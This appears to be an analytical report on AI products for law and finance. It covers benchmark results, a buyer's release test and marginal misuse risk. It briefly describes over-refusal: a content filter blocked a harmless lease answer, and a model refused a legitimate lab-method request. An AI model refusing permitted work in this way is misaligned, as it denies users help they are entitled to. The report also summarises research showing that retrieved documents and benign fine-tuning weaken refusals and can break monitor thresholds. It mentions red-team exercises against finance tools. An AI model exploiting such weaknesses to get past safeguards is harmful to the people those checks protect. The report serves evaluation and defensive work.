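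Suppliers can leave too. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, on 14 August 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026) reports that two weeks later OpenAI proposed to cut off its models inside Cursor on 12 November because of the new ownership. Cursor had some protection because it had already built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi.

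### Harvey trains its own model

Harvey has begun to do the same. In the second half of 2026 it presented Harvey Tenet, which it made by training Kimi K3 further. Harvey says this research aims to build legal models from open weights and to let law firms build specialised models that they own.

Harvey and Fireworks trained Tenet on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each contains a short request like one a partner might send, a client's documents and an expert's marking guide, with 50 criteria on average. The model searches the files and drafts the work. A second model marks the result, and training makes the better-scoring approaches more likely, with a small preference for shorter work. Harvey used about 150 Nvidia chips for two months. It used no customer data. Companies such as Mercor supplied material from human experts instead, so a developer's access to customers isn't the only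 way to get good training data.

On the main test, Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark, a task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as Kimi K3 and came second among the models compared. The gain was 9 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly a tenth of tasks to a fifth, so a lawyer would still have something to correct in most of them. Tenet came first on a related contracts test, but it beat Kimi K3 by only 2 points, equivalent to one of the test's 50 tasks.

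Tenet also beat Kimi K3 on tests by Mercor and the legal company Crosby that were not part of Tenet's training. Some of the improvement may come from the software Harvey puts around the model. Running the original Kimi K3 in that software raised its score on one Mercor test from 58.8% to 67.5%.

The savings are clearest on narrower jobs. Harvey trained another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to extract information from large sets of documents. It gave better answers and citations than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost. Law firms do a lot of this work, and Harvey would no longer need to pay OpenAI or Anthropic for it.

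Harvey's Tenet is still a research preview. General models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic beat Harvey's earlier proprietary system, according to Sacra's *Glean for law*. This time, Harvey can start again from each new open-weight model at modest expense. By comparison, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

If other customers follow Harvey, frontier developers will also stop seeing how those customers use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic can't screen requests to a model that someone else trained and runs. That matters little for contract review but would matter a good deal if security companies did the same.

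### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter figures a week later. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The figures Sacra reports separate usage charges from subscriptions but not law from finance, so they don't show how much any industry-specific product earns.

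The prospectus shows how much Anthropic depends on large customers. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, as McEachran (2026) reported in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, but the five largest together provided about 25%. Anthropic expects to keep earning "a significant portion of our revenue from a limited number of customers" and warns that some customers may come to provide a larger share.

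Smaller customers are much less likely to influence Anthropic's plans. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay the company at least $1 million a year, so losing one contract-review startup would barely affect its revenue. This probably helps explain why Anthropic was willing to compete with its legal customers. Outsiders can't tell whether any of its five largest customers also sells a product that competes with Claude's.

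Anthropic is in a weaker position with the cloud companies. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As Fried notes, all three are also its investors, computing suppliers and competitors. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing. Google can offer its own Gemini models to the same customers on the same platform. Selling domain products directly would give Anthropic customer relationships that don't depend on a competitor. This may be as strong a reason for selling them as the revenue, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

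According to Nolan, the prospectus warns that the conflict with the Pentagon could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protection. A bank that uses Claude in its daily work therefore has to consider Anthropic's disputes as well as its prices.

### Competitive pressure and release timing

Competition could lead developers to release domain products sooner or with weaker safeguards. Launch dates are consistent with the first possibility. OpenAI's finance plugins for Codex came four weeks after Anthropic's finance templates, and its legal business about three weeks after Anthropic's main legal launch. The two companies' security launches in April 2026 were also close together.

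Dates alone can't show that one launch caused another. Hiring a senior executive usually takes longer than three weeks, so OpenAI had presumably begun planning its legal business before Anthropic's launch on 12 May. It may have been responding to February's plugin, or to its own customers. Both companies talk to the same banks and law firms, and their models became good enough for this work at around the same time. A researcher would need the original release date to show that competition brought a release forward, and would need to know which planned tests the developer shortened or dropped to show that safety work suffered. Neither company has published this information for its domain products.

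Anthropic's statements to investors are more direct about pressure in general. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company won't slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. These are reasons to keep up with competitors on general models, but they don't show that Anthropic has weakened a safeguard on a legal or financial product.

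Enforcement also costs revenue. Customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms provided between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this usage was distillation, in which a competitor queries a model a huge number of times to train its own. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop distillation, but it has less to gain financially from turning away a paying customer whose misuse harms somebody else.

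Developers have also held products back at a commercial cost. OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking abilities while competing with Anthropic for business customers. Anthropic has likewise restricted Mythos, which it has used with partners to find and fix security flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Anthropic's directors have legal room for such decisions because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. That duty doesn't specify how much revenue the company should give up for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to do so.

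The delay of Astra and the limits on Mythos are good evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always determine how a product is released. But both cases involved hacking, a danger that the companies' safety frameworks cover and that outsiders watch closely. A contract-review tool that misses a liability clause would not reach any threshold in those frameworks. If a developer cut two weeks of testing for such a tool to match a competitor, its customers would probably notice only the earlier launch.

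## Choosing how to build the product and testing whether it works: law and finance

A developer that has picked an industry can usually start by configuring an existing model, which means writing instructions for it and connecting it to data. This takes engineers' time but doesn't require a training run. Further training costs more and takes longer, so it makes sense mainly when customers need something that instructions and data can't supply.

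### When a configuration is enough

In legal research, access to data and tools can by itself substantially improve a general model's results. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models on 413 research questions written by practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9% of them completely and with valid sources when it could search the web and a case-law database, but only 8.7% with no tools and a single attempt. The marking exaggerates the drop somewhat, because one invalid link fails the whole answer and a model without web access can't check its links. But the model's score with partial credit also fell, from 85.4% to 63.0%, so its answers lacked legal content as well as valid links.

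The choice of model still matters. With the same tools, the weakest of the 13 models answered only 12.6% of the questions, and a better search index seems unlikely to make up a 30-point difference.

Further training is worthwhile in narrower circumstances. One is when customers need the developer to remove a trained refusal, as with OpenAI's security models. Another is when a company repeats a job so often that a cheap specialised model saves a lot of money. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, the public leaderboard for the same test, included a model called GLM Legal on 5 November 2026. Its name suggests further training for law. It scored 41.83% at five cents a question, while GLM 5.3, a general model from the same family, scored 49.04% at $2.24. The lower price might matter more than the lower score to a company that runs millions of searches, though surely not to a lawyer with a single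 important question.

Configurations are also quicker to release. OpenAI launched Astra for Law two weeks after the model it runs on, whereas Harvey needed two months of computing to train Tenet.

When a new general model comes out, a developer can reuse the same instructions and index with it, but updating a trained variant means repeating the training. The new model isn't always better at the job. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.08%, while the next Sol model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 28.85%. A developer that switched to the newer model without testing it would probably have made its legal research product much worse.

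Training a model further requires more testing than configuring it. A developer that configures a model has to check the parts it added: whether the search finds the right documents, whether connectors respect each user's permissions, and whether the instructions help. It can rely on the general model's system card for much of the rest. Further training can change a model's behavior far outside the intended field, so the developer should also repeat the general safety tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule for choosing between the two approaches, and this comparison is partly an inference from what they and their customers have released.

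### What OpenAI added to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI left the model unchanged and mainly added a search index of more than 230 million web addresses. The index covers US court decisions, statutes, regulations, court rules and government agency rulings, and OpenAI adds sources daily. Riley reports that the court decisions come from CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The index is broad, but a research tool also has to find the right paragraph in a long opinion.

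OpenAI then added instructions for legal analysis. Lawyers and legal engineers contributed nine plugins with 47 skills, in addition to the 26 from legal technology companies. The plugins connect ChatGPT to the systems where firms keep their documents and manage their cases. OpenAI's launch score measures legal research, so it is weak evidence of how well the plugins work.

Selected firms got access first, through ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI promised a version for software developers but gave no date or price. Starting with a few firms gave OpenAI time to work on problems that a research test would miss. For example, a tool that searches a law firm's own files could answer every question correctly and still show lawyers information about another client that they should not see. Latham & Watkins is helping OpenAI design ethical walls, which keep one client's information away from lawyers in the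 same firm who act for another.

### How lawyers built and marked the test

For its launch result, OpenAI used questions from Legal Research Bench, by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Fifteen practising lawyers, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions. They invented sets of facts so that a model couldn't just recall an answer, and kept only questions on which lawyers could agree. For each question, they wrote a model answer, a list of sources and a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain. Each question took about four hours of lawyers' time.

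The rubrics have nine criteria on average. Each criterion is worth one, two or three points, with the central legal conclusion worth three. Under the main measure, all-pass, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion and all its cited links are valid.

One sample question concerns a Virginia haulage company that leased two refrigerated trailers. The compressors failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the company stopped paying the finance firm that owned the trailers. Under Virginia law, the company generally has to keep paying, because the finance firm in this kind of lease isn't responsible for defects in the goods. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but met only 11 of the rubric's 12 criteria, while Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but cited no authority, so both answers failed.

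Another AI model, GPT-5.4, marks the answers. To check its marking, Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers mark 341 criteria across 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the lawyers 87.4% of the time. The human baseline was 83.4%, which shows that experienced lawyers often disagree about whether an answer has met a criterion. The researchers found no sign that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was lenient towards OpenAI's products.

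### What the launch result shows about retrieval

Astra for Law passed 54% of 200 questions, and GPT-6 Astra with only web search passed 38.7%. Riley reports that both ran at their highest reasoning effort. No whole number of questions out of 200 gives 38.7%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.

The difference is 15.3 points. If the two results are treated as independent, as though each system had answered its own set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is

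√(0.54 × 0.46 / 200 + 0.387 × 0.613 / 200) ≈ 0.049.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10 points, so the true gain plausibly lies between 5 and 25 points.

The two systems actually answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. Drozdov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 among their 13 models. If the correlation was similar here, the margin of error would shrink to about 7.5 points. With either margin, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. OpenAI could give a better estimate by publishing how many questions only one of the two systems passed.

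The cause of the gain is less certain because OpenAI added the index and the instructions together. Two of its other measurements suggest that better retrieval was at least part of the cause. On case-law questions, Astra for Law found 24% more of the cases that the lawyers' reference answers relied on. On a separate set, in its best result, it retrieved 54% more of the relevant passages from the correct opinions.

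Access to case law alone may not explain OpenAI's gain. Vals AI gives every model on its leaderboard a CourtListener search, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42% there, almost the same as in OpenAI's test with only web search. Vals AI used a different set of 208 questions and its own settings, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the gain came from finding better passages, from the statutes and regulations in the index, or from the instructions. Testing the index without the instructions would help separate these explanations.

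A law firm might get as much from choosing a different general model. In November, five general models using only the benchmark's standard tools scored between 54.81% and 55.77% on the leaderboard, a difference of two questions. Their costs differed far more. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 a question and took about five minutes, while Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score but cost $23.06 a question and took nearly an hour.

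### What a 46% failure rate means for a lawyer

Astra for Law failed about 92 of the 200 questions. Some of those answers may only have lacked a secondary point or had a broken link, so not all of them would have misled a client. Among the models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, about 41% of failures missed at least one of the most important criteria. If that share also held for Astra for Law, roughly one answer in five would have had a serious error or omission. This is only a rough estimate, because the 41% figure comes from older models without OpenAI's index.

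The lawyer doesn't know in advance which answers are bad. Following the links can reveal a misquoted case, but to find an exception that the answer doesn't mention, the lawyer has to redo some of the research. The risk of an error also grows when advice depends on several answers. If a memo relied on three answers, each with an independent 54% chance of being complete, all three would be complete only about one time in six.

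The risk varies by field of law. On the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of the questions about health law but only 18% (four of 22) of those about family law. Every model does worse on questions that require it to reconcile conflicting authorities, which are often the questions for which a client most needs a lawyer.

The product can still be useful, because lawyers can use an incomplete answer as a starting point and many of the questions they look up in a day are easier than the test questions. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many questions a lawyer would pass under the same rules and time limit. But a product that fails 46% of the time on this test isn't a substitute for a lawyer's own research, and Drozdov and colleagues warn against using AI research without a licensed lawyer's review.

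### The November 2026 update

OpenAI released a new version of Astra for Law on 17 November and let every ChatGPT Enterprise customer request access. According to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026), it ranked first on Harvey LAB-AA, an evaluation covering 24 areas of law. OpenAI also calls it a "top performer", which doesn't necessarily mean it ranked first, on Vals AI's Legal Research Bench and on a test of writing court briefs.

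The update came two months after the launch. A firm that tested the September version can't assume its results still apply, even though the product's name is the same.

### Claude for Financial Services, from research assistant to agents

Anthropic's finance product has also relied on configuration. It began in 2025 mainly as a research assistant, but the ten agent templates of May 2026 are for longer jobs. Quartz (2026) lists credit memos and customer identity checks among them. *Anthropic launches AI agents for financial services* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the company launched add-ins for Microsoft's office software and new data partnerships at the same time.

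Some templates do accounting work. According to Claw Times, one reconciles accounts in the general ledger, and another works through the month-end checklist, prepares journal entries and produces reports. A third audits the finished statements. Anthropic describes an agent that reviews valuations during a month-end close lasting several hours. These agents have limited permissions, and the log of their actions helps people reconstruct a mistake, but only after someone suspects one.

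This change affects what a test needs to measure. An analyst can check a single figure against its source, but an agent that closes the accounts makes many small decisions, and an early mistake can carry through to the final report.

The benchmark score from the launch doesn't show how well the templates handle this. AdvancedAI (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark with 64.37% in May. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.7 for the templates, according to Claw Times, but the score is for the general model. A bank would want to know whether Claude does better with a template than with a few paragraphs of ordinary instructions. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with and without its legal additions was more useful for this.

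The score is also out of date, because Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On the legal research leaderboard, these scored 43.75%, 55.29% and 50.48%, compared with 38.46% for Opus 4.7. Their finance scores probably differ from Opus 4.7's too, and the latest version may not score highest.

Accounting has some checks that legal research lacks. Ordinary software can flag two ledgers that don't match. But a cost entered in the wrong account can leave the books balanced. The template that audits statements might catch this, though it may repeat the mistake if it uses the same model as the agent that closed the accounts. A bank should therefore test the template and the agent together, with errors planted in the accounts.

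### Weaknesses in the published scores

Sellers choose which scores to advertise, and even accurate scores can mislead buyers. Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a set of shorter legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56% in October 2026. It scored 49.52% on Legal Research Bench. A buyer who saw only the first score would expect a much more reliable research tool than the second suggests.

OpenAI deserves some credit for using the harder test. However, its 200 questions came from the validation set, which Vals AI licenses to customers, while the 208 questions behind the leaderboard are private. A developer with a licence could adjust its index and instructions until it did better on the validation questions, and the gain might not carry over to new ones. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. A result on the private questions would show whether its system does as well on questions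 OpenAI hasn't seen.

Other tests come from customers. Harvey buys OpenAI's models and helped develop the brief-writing test in OpenAI's November announcement. Niko Grupen and Gabe Pereyra, who helped write Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, have also publicly praised GPT-6 Astra. Pereyra praised it in a customer story on OpenAI's website, *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Grupen called the model "a significant quality improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

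On Vals AI's leaderboard, by contrast, Sol passed 100 questions and Astra 82. Both results could be right, because the tests differ. Harvey's benchmark gives the model a client's documents to work from, while Vals AI's questions require it to find the law itself. Harvey also has reasons not to flatter OpenAI, since it trains its own model and competes with OpenAI for law firms. Harvey knows legal work well and its tests are worth reading, but they don't replace a test by someone with no commercial interest in the result.

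The way a company chooses its test questions can also distort a comparison. Toulme (2026), writing for Harvey, describes a set of case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. Such problems are useful for finding weaknesses, but some may be in the set only because a model happened to fail them. The same model would probably do a little better on a second attempt, so a new model's improvement on the set will look larger than it is.

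Benchmarks rarely measure how serious an error's consequences would be. Legal Research Bench gives more points for more important criteria, but under its all-pass rule a missing secondary authority and a wrong conclusion each count as one failure. An answer that admits uncertainty gets no credit for doing so, even though it is much safer than a confident mistake. The consequences of errors vary just as much in finance. A bank loses some time if an agent sends an innocent customer's file to compliance staff, but it could face a large fine if the agent overlooks a customer who is under sanctions.

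Developers also assume that human review will catch errors, and Anthropic relies on it for its finance templates. Drozdov and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A fluent, well-organised answer can seem authoritative even when its conclusion is wrong.

An earlier study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), compared AI with lawyers but left this question open. Lawyers and four AI products answered 200 research questions. All four products outperformed the lawyers and scored within four points of one another on average, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The specialised legal tools scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT, but the leading legal AI companies did not take part. LawSites (2025) notes that the lawyers still did better on complex questions involving several jurisdictions.

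Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that the products answered each question once, with no follow-ups, and that the study didn't examine how people use them. The study therefore compared lawyers with AI, but a law firm needs to know how well lawyers do when they check AI's work. The lawyers' lower scores are also a reason to doubt that their review will catch every error.

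### A release test for a buyer or reviewer

A bank or law firm can answer most of these questions itself before adopting a product, and a developer could run the same test before launch. The numbers below are suggestions for a product that does research or prepares documents.

1. **Collect tasks from real work.** Use recent tasks that the seller hasn't seen, in roughly the proportions in which staff do them, plus some rare but costly ones. Experts should write down what a correct answer must contain before they see any output. At four hours each, 200 tasks would take 800 hours. Fifty would take 200 hours, but the margin on a pass rate near 50% would be about 14 points either way, which is enough to find a bad product but not to choose between two good ones.

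2. **Decide what would count as a pass.** Set the limits before anyone runs the test. A sensible minimum is that serious errors are no more common after human review than when staff do the same work without AI. For some mistakes, such as showing one client's documents to another, the limit should be zero. Even then, a clean result on 100 tasks would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

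3. **Compare the product with simpler alternatives.** Run the same tasks on the general model with web search, on the general model with the added data, and on the full product. Include another developer's general model with similar tools. Run each several times, because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. If the full product does no better than the general model with a page of instructions, the buyer should question the extra cost.

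4. **Mark the work blind and record the damage.** Markers shouldn't know which system produced an answer. Thomson Reuters (2026) has lawyers judge its own product's work for correctness, completeness, readability and overall judgement, which is a good start. For each error, markers should also estimate the hours or money it would have cost. They should count refusals and blocked answers separately. A content filter blocked Claude Sonnet 5's answer to the trailer question, although nothing about leasing a trailer is dangerous.

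5. **Measure the review.** Give staff a normal workload that includes answers with known errors, some of them omissions, and don't tell them which answers contain errors. Record how many they catch and how long it takes. If one answer in five has a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of them, one in 25 still gets through. If the review takes as long as doing the work from scratch, the product saves nothing.

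6. **Test again after every change.** Repeat the test when the developer changes the model, the index, the instructions or a connector, and keep some tasks back so that nobody can adjust the product to fit them. The contract should require the seller to announce such changes and to keep the old version available until the buyer has finished testing. Without that term, a firm could find out about a worse model only after its staff have used it on clients' work.

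## Judging whether the product makes misuse more likely

A release test like the one above mostly finds mistakes that would hurt honest customers. But some customers will get what they ask for and use it to hurt someone else. The general model might have given them the same help, so a reviewer has to estimate the product's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people could do without it.

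### Misuse, error and unauthorised action

Misuse requires someone with bad intentions. A fund manager who asks Claude for a false account statement and sends it to investors has misused it. If an honest manager asks for a correct statement and gets a wrong one, Claude has made an error. If the manager asked only for a draft but Claude sends the statement to investors, it has taken an unauthorised action, even if every figure is right.

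OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra treats misuse separately from unauthorised action. On misuse, OpenAI looked at how the model handles requests to help commit fraud. It also looked at whether the model itself makes unauthorised transactions, loses data or takes excessive access while browsing and doing office work. OpenAI reports that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects, but the overview gives no figures for either.

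The remedies differ too. Vetting customers can keep out a fraudster but won't prevent a wrong figure in an honest customer's accounts. Requiring a person to approve each payment can stop the model from sending one by itself, but it won't prevent fraud if the person approving is the fraudster.

### The expected-harm comparison

The expected harm from misuse is roughly

H = N × c × s × D

where N is the number of ill-intentioned users, c is the share of their harmful requests that the product completes, s is the chance that a completed request leads to the harm they want, and D is the damage if it does. If one person can repeat the misuse cheaply, as with scam letters, N should count attempts instead of people.

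The general model stays on sale after the domain product launches, and anyone who fails the vetting can go back to it. The product therefore changes the outcome only for the ill-intentioned people who get into it. If there are n of them,

added harm = n × (c₁ × s₁ × D₁ − c₀ × s₀ × D₀)

Terms marked 1 describe the domain product, and terms marked 0 describe the best alternative these people would otherwise have used, usually the general model with its normal safeguards on.

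Suppose that 1,000 people each try once to misuse a general model. It completes 2% of their requests, and 1% of the completed requests lead to real harm, so on average there are 0.2 harmful successes. Five of these people then pass the vetting for a product that completes 95% of such requests. If each tries once with the product, they add about 0.05 harmful successes, which increases the harm by almost a quarter even though the vetting kept out the other 995 people. If the product also doubled the chance that a completed request leads to harm, the increase would be almost half. The completion rates match OpenAI's internal test of its security models, and the other numbers are invented.

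Vetted access can reduce total harm only indirectly, by giving legitimate experts an alternative to the general model so that the developer can keep that model strict.

The table shows which part of the calculation each kind of packaging probably changes. Most entries are inferences from how the products work.

| What the developer adds | Ill-intentioned users | Requests completed | Chance of success | Damage |
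|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and templates | Little change | Little change | Slightly higher, since the user needs less skill | Little change |
| Connectors to private data | More of them are insiders | Higher for some models | Higher, since the model has specific facts | Higher |
| Power to act in other programs | Little change | Little change | Higher, since fewer steps remain for the user | Higher if nobody checks first |
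| Training that removes refusals | Higher unless access is restricted | Much higher | Higher if the training also adds skill | Little change |
| Vetted access | Lower | No change by itself | Possibly higher among those admitted | Possibly higher |

Someone who passes vetting as a member of a research institute probably has access to a laboratory and the training to use it. There may be very few such people with bad intentions, but each one who does have them is more dangerous than a typical member of the public.

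No developer seems to have published estimates of all four parts for a domain product, and nobody can measure the success rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. A reviewer can still often work out which parts a change affects and whether it raises or lowers them.

### Was the ability already there?

One reason to think packaging adds little is that the general model may already have the relevant abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to five targets. Putting such a model into a product for drug companies doesn't create the ability to design proteins.

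A customer may also find the same help at another company. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im, describes a researcher's request for a report on a method for breaking open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the other models tested answered, including four open-weight ones. An expert in molecular biology scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5's at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test shows that one company's refusal may not be much of an obstacle, but it used a single, legitimate question and one marker, so it isn't evidence of whether the open-weight models would help with a weapon.

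The argument is wrong if it assumes that the public can use everything a model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to the less capable Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they "could not find anywhere else". A product that gave a virologist Fable 5's full ability would therefore offer much more than the Opus 5 answers they get on the ordinary service, even without any new training.

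The alternative also changes over time. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology screening, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. If a developer loosens the safeguards on its general model, the marginal risk of a domain product falls even though the product itself is no safer. The total risk matters as well, because a reviewer who looked only at marginal risk could approve a long series of releases, each slightly riskier than the last.

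There are four reasons to think that packaging a model as a product adds substantially to the risk of misuse: the product saves effort, supplies private data, can take actions, and people may trust it more than they should. Saving effort matters most for misuse that depends on volume or that unskilled people couldn't otherwise manage. It matters less if the product doesn't help with the hard part. For example, a con artist already has plenty of ways to write a letter, but still has to find victims and move their money.

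Private data is different because the general model can't supply it. If the product can act on its own, a person no longer has to take the last steps, and colleagues lose the chance to notice something odd in them. People will probably also trust a false credit memo in a bank's own format, with a source link beside each figure, more than a page of text pasted from a chatbot, and so check it less. There is much better experimental evidence about the effect of adding documents than about this effect of trust.

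### How documents affect refusals

Legal and finance products usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from passages found by a search. One might expect this to make the model safer, since it can rely on trusted documents.

Researchers at the financial data company Bloomberg and two universities found the opposite for most of the models they tested (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*). They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and had another AI model judge the answers. The share of unsafe answers rose sharply with the documents for eight of the 11. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%.

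Harmful documents explain only a small part of the rise in unsafe answers when a model is given retrieved documents. About 95% of the sets of retrieved documents contained no harmful answer to the question. Even with the sets without one, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 11.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

An and colleagues saw models give harmful answers based on harmless documents. One model used a document about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their training, even when told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that models fail to refuse because requests to summarise sources differ from the requests used in safety training.

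A later experiment supports only part of this account. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled which documents each model received instead of leaving that to a search engine. It tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions in four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

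The models gave the correct harmful answer much more often when they had a document containing it. Ministral-3-8B did so for 26.0% of the questions without the document and 90.7% with it, while Llama-3.1-8B went from 6.4% to 41.3%. These figures combine willingness with knowledge, because a model without the document may be willing to help but get the answer wrong. Both c and s in the formula went up.

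Documents that were merely on the topic had much less effect. Three of the five models gave harmful answers at roughly their original rate or below, and a fourth stayed slightly above it. Only Qwen-2.5-7B remained clearly more harmful. In one case, it refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related documents, it wrote that they lacked the answer and then supplied one from its own knowledge. Random documents produced the safest behaviour, so extra text alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

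The contents of the collection therefore matter most for a domain product. A law firm's files from a fraud trial may explain exactly how the defendant committed the fraud, and a bank's compliance manual may list the transaction sizes that trigger a review. Both experiments mostly used small or old models without the system-level safeguards of a commercial product, so their percentages don't apply directly to Astra for Law or Claude's finance templates. But they give a developer good reason to repeat its refusal tests with documents like the customer's in the collection.

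Those tests also need a definition of harm that suits the product. When tested without documents, Llama-3-8B's weakest areas included unauthorised practice of law and tailored financial advice. Those are serious problems in a consumer chatbot, but law firms and investment advisers pay for help with similar work.

### How harmless training affects refusals

Training a model further for a product can also weaken its refusals, even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, and several other groups have found it since, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). Developers can filter out toxic examples, but the filter will usually miss examples that contain nothing harmful and still weaken safety.

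Some harmless fine-tuning data damages a model's refusal behavior more than other data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects earlier findings that link greater damage to examples that resemble harmful ones, unusual examples, and general instructions rather than narrow tasks. If the last finding holds for larger models, training on thousands of contract comparisons would be safer than training on open-ended conversations with lawyers.

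Training a model on harmless data can make it less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B both became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful examples. A method that limits changes to the models' refusals preserved much more of their safety, but it can reduce accuracy. In a related test with harmful training data, a Qwen model with this protection solved 63.5% of the maths problems, compared with 72.5% after ordinary training. A developer selling a product for its accuracy might be reluctant to accept that loss.

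The models still seem able to recognise harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* reports that after training on harmless data, a simple test of a model's internal activity could still pick out harmful requests, even though the model refused fewer of them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that the training disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal, which would explain why refusals can recover. A developer might use the internal signal to monitor requests, but would have to check the monitor's settings after any further training, because in one earlier experiment that trained on a few harmful examples, the signal still ranked requests mostly correctly but the old cut-off stopped working.

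Narrow training can affect more than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave well beyond that task. The same year, Cloud and colleagues found that models can pick up behavioural traits from seemingly unrelated data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) treats both results as parts of one broad problem. The results don't show that training a security model to find flaws will make it malicious, since finding a flaw for someone who wants to fix it is quite different from slipping one into their program.

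Frontier developers can also repeat the safety training after adding the new skills, then test whether the refusals have come back. Most of these experiments leave out this option.

### Fraud in finance

The marginal risk of email scams from a finance product is probably close to zero. Any general model can write a plausible scam email, and a product sold only to financial institutions is harder to get.

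Employees of those institutions are a more serious concern. A banker might ask for a summary of all the information the bank holds on a company. This is ordinary work if the banker is advising that company on a merger, but it's the first step in insider dealing if the banker is from another team and plans to buy the shares. Refusal training can't reliably separate the two cases because the request is worded the same way in both, but the bank's own permissions can, as long as the connector enforces them.

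General safety filters were not made for risks specific to one industry. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists risks for investment firms and their technology suppliers. The list has 12 categories of content, plus two for the rules of a particular country or product. The financial misconduct category covers non-public information, coordination between traders, market manipulation and bribery. Another category is impartiality, which matters to a company that sells market data and doesn't want its software to recommend shares.

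The researchers, who work at Bloomberg, then tested four open filters on 10,400 requests from exercises in which staff tried to make finance tools misbehave. People had labelled 5,898 of the requests as unsafe. With their normal settings, the filters caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe requests and between 1% and 12% of the tools' unsafe answers.

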